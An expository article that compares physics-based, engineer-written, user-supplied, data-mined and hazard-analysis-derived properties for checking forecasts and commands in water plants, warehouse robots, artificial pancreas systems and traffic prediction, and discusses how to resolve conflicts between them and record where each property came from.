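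Some of the extra mined rules cover something new. None of the engineers' rules could reveal an attack on two WADI pumps that was meant to burst pipes, but the mined rule "if pump 2 is off, pumps 4 and 6 are off" detected 95.46% of the attack's seconds without a false alarm. About 65% of the mined SWaT rules also connect stages of the plant that aren't neighbours, while the engineers' rules stayed within one stage or two adjacent ones. That limitation is specific to this list of engineers' rules, because Yoong and colleagues derived a rule from the plant's design that links a tank in the third stage to pumps in the first.

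A rule connecting distant stages may reflect how the operators happened to run the plant. WADI's preset demand drives the whole system. If two consumer tanks always filled at the same hour during the recorded fortnight, a rule miner could turn that schedule into a rule, and the rule would also hold in a test with the same schedule. In a real town, a school holiday could change demand enough to break the rule.

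### From detecting attacks to constraining forecasts

As with the red-light rule, a high detection rate is useful in an alarm but a drawback in a constraint on forecasts. A predictor that had to satisfy the larger SWaT rule set would get the plant's state wrong in at least 78.8% of attack seconds.

The false-alarm rate is more useful for judging a constraint because it is the share of normal seconds in which enforcing the rules would change even a perfect forecast. The mined rules were more reliable by that measure in this test.

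That still doesn't show that the rules would improve a forecast. The study included a neural network that forecast each second's readings from the previous 60, but nobody applied the rules to its forecasts. The network served only as a detector for comparison, raising an alarm when its error was large.

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues mined something closer to what a predictor needs. Their program, GeCo, fits an equation to each sensor from a set of templates. For the level h of SWaT's first tank, it found

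hₜ = 1.0·hₜ₋₁ + 0.192·inflow − 0.197·outflow + 0.009.

This is the tank's water balance again, recovered from data without anyone supplying the law. In the exact law, the inflow and outflow have the same coefficient and there is no constant. Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues call the constant mostly negligible, which is reasonable for detecting attacks because GeCo predicts only one small step at a time. But with one-second steps and levels in millimetres, the constant adds about 78 cm a day to the predicted level of an idle tank. A long forecast needs the exact law, with only the tank's area taken from the data.

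According to the same paper, GeCo performed on par with expert-derived rules at detection. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that mined rules can match engineers' rules at this task with far less human work.

### Other comparisons, and a plant that changes

Mathur, a co-author of the 2019 comparison, had worked on an earlier one at a water treatment plant. In *Integrating Design and Data Centric Approaches to Generate Invariants*, Umer, Mathur and colleagues (2017) concluded that neither the design nor the data was adequate by itself. In *Generating invariants using design and data-centric approaches for distributed attack detection*, Umer, Mathur and colleagues (2020) then compared association rules from a scaled-down treatment plant with design rules from the literature. *Comparison of Design-Centric and Data-Centric Methods for Distributed Attack Detection* (Leopold et al.,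 2020) extended the comparison to several mining methods, judging them by their true and false positives. All of these studies concern water treatment, so they provide little evidence about robots or power grids.

Newer papers report better detection on the same two plants. *Anomaly detection using invariant rules in Industrial Control Systems* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) mines rules about how a reading's trend changes, for instance from rising to steady, and reports substantially higher recall (the share of attacks detected) than Feng and colleagues' method. *InvarLLM* (2024) uses a language model to draft invariants from documents, discards those that the records contradict, and reports 100% precision at both plants, meaning that every alarm was correct. Precision does not count missed attacks, so a detector that raised a single correct alarm and missed every other attack would also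 score 100%.

False alarms matter a great deal at a real plant, which may go years without an attack and whose operators have to investigate each alarm. Wolsing, Kus and colleagues (2023) write that industrial detectors which learn normal behaviour from data still raise too many. Feng and colleagues' results suggest one reason, since all four mined sets had a higher false-alarm rate on the test days than the tolerance used to select them. The rates were 0.02% and 0.03% for a tolerance of 0.01%, and 0.12% and 0.21% for a tolerance of 0.1%. Feng and colleagues consider the differences small. Choosing the settings that give the most rules within a tolerance will tend to push the later rate above it, and a plant that is still recovering from an attack may break rules in seconds labelled normal. But the rates exceeded the tolerances within days of the training period, at plants that nobody had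 rebuilt. Feng and colleagues also warn that records covering only part of a plant's normal operation can cause many false alarms.

*iADCPS* (2025) tested detectors on a changing plant by editing the SWaT and WADI records. In some tests, the researchers deleted the data from one to five randomly chosen sensors and actuators, and in others they also replaced devices. Deleting data imitates the loss of a sensor fairly well. It is less realistic for a pump, because removing a real pump would change the levels and flows around it, which the edited records leave unchanged.

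Real changes over time would provide a better test. *Datasets*, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, lists SWaT recordings from December 2015 to March 2026, along with complete sets of design-based and data-based invariants. Researchers could check both sets against recordings of normal operation from 2026 and count the alarms. For each rule that failed, they would need the plant's maintenance log to determine whether the equipment had changed or the rule had been wrong from the start.

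## What each origin leaves out, and how origins are combined

The staged attacks on the water plants in Singapore exposed only those gaps in the engineers' rules that an attack happened to use. Every test of completeness has this limit, because engineers can't find a missing property by examining the set of properties alone. They have to compare the set with something else, such as a list of hazards, a model of the system or a record of past failures, and each of these has gaps too.

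### A warehouse robot and a worker with a stack of boxes

Suppose a robot is driving down the main aisle of a warehouse at 2 m/s and is 6 m from a crossing. Ceiling cameras show a worker 4.2 m from the crossing, walking towards it along a side aisle at 1.4 m/s. If neither changes speed, they will collide in three seconds. The robot slows only if its predictor forecasts that the worker will be in its way.

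The predictor forecasts that the worker will walk on for two seconds, then stop 1 m short of the robot's path and let it pass. Stopping from 1.4 m/s within 0.4 m takes a deceleration of 1.4²/(2 × 0.4), or 2.45 m/s². The warehouse checks every forecast against one property from each origin:

| Property | Origin | Value in this forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The worker speeds up or brakes at no more than 4.9 m/s², the limit for shoes with a friction coefficient of 0.5 | Physics | 2.45 m/s² |
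| The worker moves at no more than 1.6 m/s, the walking speed assumed in ISO/TS 15066 | Domain rule | 1.4 m/s |
| Nobody enters aisle 7 before Friday, because painters are working there | User (the shift supervisor) | The worker stays in aisle 4 |
| The worker stays within 0.8 m of the aisle's centre line | Mined from six weeks of camera records | 0.2 m |

The forecast passes all four checks, and it is a sensible guess because most workers in the records stopped for robots. But this worker is carrying a stack of boxes that hides the robot, and walks into its path.

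People don't give way to a vehicle they haven't noticed. A property that captures this, with a tolerance of 0.3 m/s below the worker's present speed, is

always[0,3](view blocked → speed ≥ 1.1).

The forecast speed drops to zero, so the forecast violates the property by 1.1 m/s. The property will sometimes be false, since a worker may stop to put the boxes down. When that happens, the robot brakes unnecessarily and loses a few seconds, which is much less serious than hitting someone.

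Even with this addition, the set isn't complete. All five properties concern a worker the cameras have detected, so none of them rules out a forecast that omits a second worker hidden behind a shelf.

### Hazard lists, simulators and incident reports

For each hazard on a list, engineers can look for a property that would exclude a forecast leading to it. The result depends on how specific the entries are. "The robot hits a worker" might look covered, because all four original properties restrict how or where a worker moves. "The robot hits a worker who can't see it" would have exposed the gap. The list also omits hazards that nobody thought of, such as a robot that stops as it should but blocks a fire exit.

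With a model of the system, a program can search for gaps by falsification, the kind of counterexample search that Jin and colleagues used in mining. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses a language model for the search. Unlike an ordinary optimiser, the language model receives the names of the inputs and outputs, the resulting traces and the times when robustness was lowest. Engineers could test completeness by having such a program look for a run in which the forecasts satisfy every property but the robot and the worker still touch. Any such run reveals a gap. But if the simulated workers always notice robots, no search will find the collision with the worker carrying boxes.

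Past failures have an advantage over simulated ones because they really happened. Suppose the warehouse has reports of 12 near misses and the properties would have excluded the bad forecast in every one. If the reports are a random sample, the engineers can be 95% confident that the properties catch at least 78% of such failures (0.05 to the power 1/12), so the properties may still miss more than a fifth. The calculation is invalid if the engineers wrote the properties after reading the same 12 reports. It also leaves out failures that staff never reported and failures that haven't happened yet.

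### Which command is unsafe in which context

Hazard analysis can supply the structure of a property as well as a standard for judging the whole set of properties. Engineers start from an accident and work back to the commands that could cause it. A command such as "keep driving" is unsafe only in some contexts, so they look for those contexts.

For the warehouse robot, they might combine three commands (keep speed, slow down, stop) with two facts about the worker: whether the worker is approaching and whether anything blocks the worker's view. This gives 12 cases. Keeping speed is unsafe if a worker is approaching with a blocked view, which leads to the template

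always(worker approaching ∧ view blocked ∧ time to crossing < τ → not "keep speed").

Records of near misses can then supply τ. The grid makes it hard to overlook the worker with the boxes, if someone included visibility among the facts to combine. The template also restricts the robot's commands rather than the forecast, so it protects the worker even if the predictor is wrong.

### Insulin rules from hazard analysis, thresholds from data

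*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for people with type 1 diabetes. An artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood glucose every few minutes, and its controller sends a pump commands that set the insulin dose. The monitor sits between the controller and the pump and checks each command. Their longer paper, *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, adds a driving system and data from real patients.

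The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the accidents and the hazards that lead to them. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death from low glucose, and too little can cause tissue damage from high glucose.
2. Choose what to observe. The researchers used the glucose level, the insulin still active in the body ("insulin on board"), and whether each is rising or falling.
3. List the combinations of these contexts with the four possible commands, which are to increase, decrease, keep or stop the insulin.
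4. Mark the combinations that could lead to a hazard.

The first two steps need experts, while software can do the third and simulations can help with the fourth. The result was 12 rules in STL. The first is

always(glucose above target and rising ∧ insulin on board falling and below β₁ → not "decrease").

Listing the combinations also helps other people find gaps. For example, as printed, no rule forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target but steady, regardless of how much insulin is already active. The exception is when glucose is low enough to trigger a separate rule that stops the pump. This gap may do little harm, because other rules apply as soon as glucose starts to fall.

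The analysis gives no value for β₁, which differs between patients. To find it, the researchers corrupted the controller's variables in simulations, for example by freezing a reading or setting a value to its maximum, and collected the runs that became hazardous. Suppose three hazardous runs began when the controller cut insulin with 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3 units on board. β₁ has to be above 1.3 to catch all three, but a β₁ of 5 would cause constant false alarms. If r is the margin by which a hazardous run falls within the rule's limit, the 2021 paper chooses the threshold that minimises the average of

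e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

This is about 0.38 when r is 0.5 and 0.88 when r is −0.5, so the loss for missing a hazardous run is more than twice the loss for catching it by the same margin. The loss also rises again for large margins, which keeps the threshold tight.

### How the combined rules compared with single origins

Zhou and colleagues tested the insulin monitors on two pairings of a controller with a patient simulator. Each pairing had 10 simulated patients and 882 faults per patient, giving 8,820 runs of about 12 hours. They identified hazardous runs with a formula from diabetes research that turns glucose readings into a risk score. The driving test used OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in 4,800 runs of 30 seconds.

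Each alternative roughly corresponds to a single origin. One monitor applied general medical guidelines, such as keeping glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Another used equations for glucose or vehicle motion to predict the effect of each command. Two neural networks learned from the data alone. The table gives each monitor's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hazards detected.

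| Monitor | OpenAPS controller | Basal-bolus controller | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical guidelines | 0.72 | 0.75 | – |
| Equations | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Simple neural network | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Recurrent neural network (LSTM) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Hazard rules, thresholds not fitted | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Hazard rules, thresholds fitted to data | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The combination did best in both insulin tests, though it barely beat the equations in the second, and the LSTM beat it in driving. Its advantage is consistency, since each of the other monitors did much worse in at least one test. Much of this advantage comes from fitting the thresholds, especially in driving.

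The combination's lead also depends on how the baselines were written. In the 2021 paper, the guideline monitor scored 0.41 with the basal-bolus controller because it raised false alarms almost constantly. A revised version in the longer paper scored 0.75, which removed most of that lead.

Thresholds fitted only to fault-free runs missed 27% of hazards, compared with 2% for those fitted to faulty runs. This is the weakness of mining constraints from good traces. Here, simulations with deliberately introduced faults provided the necessary records of failure without endangering a patient.

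In the 2021 paper, Zhou and colleagues also let the monitors correct unsafe commands by stopping the insulin or delivering a fixed maximum. Monitors using the fitted rules prevented 54% of the hazards and caused eight new ones. A decision tree, another method that learns from data, prevented 40.3% and caused 227, because its many false alarms triggered needless corrections. The fitted rules didn't prevent the other 46% of hazards, partly because an insulin pump can't raise a patient's glucose quickly.

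The simulated patients neither ate nor exercised during the runs, so a missing rule about meals would have gone unnoticed. The longer paper therefore adds records from a clinical trial in which 168 patients used a commercial system for six months. The fitted rules scored 0.86 on these records, lower than in the simulations but still good. But the labels came from the same risk formula, so this test wouldn't reveal a danger that the formula leaves out.

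Another experiment comes close to directly testing whether the rules are complete. Zhou and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the rules and interferes only when none of their conditions holds. If the rules had left out a dangerous context, the attacker could have used it. No hazard occurred in 22,440 runs. When the researchers lowered the driving rules' limits on headway, the time gap to the car in front, some attacks succeeded, but none did with limits above one second. The fitted limits were between two and three seconds. This is strong evidence that the rules are complete for the simulated systems and the three types of attack in the experiment. The researchers warn that the monitor relies heavily on complete rules, which may be hard to derive for more complex systems.

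### People choose the template, each device supplies the numbers

Hazard analysis takes time, and a city with thousands of sensors can't repeat it for each one. *Formal Logic Enabled Personalized Federated Learning through Property Inference* (An, Johnson and Ma, 2024) presents FedSTL, a system in which each device infers the numbers in its own constraints. FedSTL uses federated learning, in which many devices train shared models without sending their data to a central computer.

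In one experiment, FedSTL forecast 24 hours of traffic from the previous five days, using records from 15 American states. People supplied a template in which flow stays within a range during each two-hour window, and the program found the tightest range that fitted each device's data. Training then penalised forecasts that left the range. FedSTL also grouped the devices by how badly each group's model violated each device's range, so that a country road could share a model with similar roads instead of a city motorway. After training, it could correct forecasts so that they stayed entirely within the range.

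Correction reduced a simple recurrent network's squared error from 0.095 to 0.076, which is 29% lower than the best competing method's 0.107. The paper's headline reduction of 54% matches a comparison with the weakest competitor.

The correction raised the transformer's satisfaction of the property to 100%, but it also raised the error about tenfold, from 0.029 to 0.287. An and colleagues describe the corrected version as the best performer, which isn't true of this network. Correcting a forecast to fit a range that contains the true value can't increase its error, so either the true flows were often outside the inferred ranges or something went wrong in the transformer's test. A problem with the test is plausible because correction reduced the error of the other three networks.

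*LOGSAFE* (2024), a later federated method, also fits templates tightly to observed data. Nesterini and colleagues make templates less rigid by letting developers choose a grammar of permitted formulas, so the miner has some freedom over structure but still uses what the developers know. But if the developers leave visibility out of the grammar, or the cameras don't record it, mining can't produce the property about the worker with the boxes.

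### Drafts from language models, checked by data and experts

Language models can suggest properties that a fixed template would exclude, because they can draw on manuals and other documents. *InvarLLM* writes each property it proposes for the water plants as an equation with open coefficients. A program then tests whether the records support the dependence between the quantities, and sets the rejection threshold automatically. This is a good way to remove invented relations, but it can't add a relation that the language model never proposed.

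*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to revise an existing rule that predicts when an automated car will keep to its lane. The rule disagreed with the outcome in 27 of 198 simulated runs. For each disagreement, a program searches for the smallest change to the inputs that reverses the outcome. It gives the original and changed cases to a language model, which proposes a small revision within a fixed grammar. Software then checks that the revision removes disagreements without contradicting other rules.

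Eight language model versions current at the time all reduced the disagreements to zero, but these were counted on the same 198 runs that had guided the revisions. Their rules also differed. Some contained limits that nothing in the system's description supported, such as "between 0 and 8" in place of "above 0". Such a limit looks cautious and fits the data perfectly, so checking it against the data can't reveal that it is unjustified.

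Experts in this study only scored the finished rules. They gave GPT-5 in its thinking mode 0.9 out of 1 for keeping its changes small, and DeepSeek's equivalent mode 0.3. An example in the paper shows why someone should read a revised rule before a car uses it. A run with the vehicle in front 4.2 units away fails and one at 4.0 passes, so the language model lowers the rule's upper limit on distance from 5.0 to 4.1. Under the new rule, being closer counts as safer. An experienced driver would suspect that something other than distance caused the failure.

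Expert review would work best both at the end and between drafting the rules and checking them against data. If a language model proposes "workers use the marked crossings", an automatic filter will discard the rule because the camera records contradict it. An expert would keep it as a rule for the site and exclude it only from the forecasts.

### When origins disagree

Some disagreements between properties disappear once engineers consider what each property is for. Suppose the fastest worker in a warehouse's records moved at 1.5 m/s, and that speed became the mined limit, although people can run several times faster. A forecast of 3 m/s breaks the mined limit but not the physical one. Correcting the forecast to 1.5 m/s could hide a worker running from a fire, so the mined limit should only raise an alarm. If the mined limit were looser than the physical one, say 15 m/s, at least one of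 them would be wrong, most likely because of a tracking error.

A user's wish can contradict physics. Suppose the manager wants a robot travelling at 2 m/s to stop within half a metre, but its brakes can slow it by only 2.5 m/s². It needs 2²/(2 × 2.5), or 0.8 m. A consistency check will find the conflict only if someone has entered both the wish and the braking limit. The physical limit has to take precedence, but deleting the wish would ignore the manager's reason for it. The engineers should offer the manager alternatives, such as driving at 1.5 m/s, which allows a stop in 0.45 m, or fitting brakes that can slow the robot by 4 m/s².

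As with the red-light rule, when people routinely break a legal rule, the robot should still follow it in its own plans but should not assume in its forecasts that people will. If a fifth of the workers ignore the marked crossings, the predictor should allow for that, and the manager should hear about the violations.

Other conflicts need a procedure to resolve them. One option is a fixed order of priority, such as physics first, then law, then users, then mined properties, which is fast and predictable. A rulebook similarly ranks the rules used to judge a car's plans. But a property's origin is a poor guide to its reliability. At the WADI water plant, ranking engineers' rules above properties mined from data would have kept a tank threshold that caused false alarms.

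Weighting suits two uncertain estimates of the same number. Suppose the supervisor estimates that workers take 3 ± 0.4 seconds to clear the crossing, and the estimate from the records is 2 ± 0.2 seconds. If the errors are independent, each estimate should be weighted by 1 divided by its squared error, so the records get four times the weight and the combined estimate is 2.2 seconds. Weighting makes no sense for a worker who will either stop or walk on, because the average forecast is that the worker moves at half speed, which fits neither case.

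Zhou and colleagues also tried weighting during training, penalising neural networks for disagreeing with hazard rules whose thresholds had not yet been fitted. The simple network's F1 score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 with the basal-bolus controller but fell from 0.93 to 0.88 in driving, where the unfitted rules were poor. Weighting can therefore let a bad rule influence a predictor without revealing that the rule is bad.

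Of these methods, only asking a person can settle what the property is meant to achieve. However, this is too slow for a robot three seconds from a crossing, and the experiments with STL formulas showed that people approve too many bad specifications. The robot therefore needs a safe default, such as slowing down at the crossing, until someone decides.

### Recording where a property came from

Whoever settles a conflict needs to know what each property rests on, and so does whoever changes the warehouse a year later. A formula contains none of this. For the warehouse, the record could look like this:

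| Property | Origin and date | Assumption | Review when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration at most 4.9 m/s² | Physics, with friction measured in March | Dry floor, usual shoes | The floor changes |
| Speed at most 1.6 m/s | ISO/TS 15066, 2016 | People walk | Staff report running |
| Nobody enters aisle 7 | Shift supervisor, Monday | The painters finish on time | Friday |
| Within 0.8 m of the centre line | Camera records, April and May | The shelves stay where they are | Anyone moves a shelf |
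| No slowing with a blocked view | Hazard analysis, June | Robots approach silently | Robots get a warning sound |

If the third row had no date, the predictor could keep excluding people from aisle 7 after the painters have left. If the fourth row didn't state its assumption, an engineer who sees many alarms after a rearrangement might blame the cameras.

The record should also include rejected versions and the reasons for each change. Gaaloul and colleagues have their program produce a log of changes and a short explanation with every revised rule. They describe a revision as a hypothesis about the conditions in which the system may operate, not as permission to widen them. The log makes it possible to undo a revision that fitted 198 simulations but fails on the road.

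Suppose the warehouse later fits its robots with beepers. Workers with blocked views now hear the robots and stop, so the last property makes the robots brake unnecessarily. An engineer who finds only "speed ≥ 1.1" in the software can't safely decide whether to delete it. With the record, the engineer can see that the property assumed silent robots, check new camera records for how often workers now stop, and keep the property where machinery noise drowns out the beepers.
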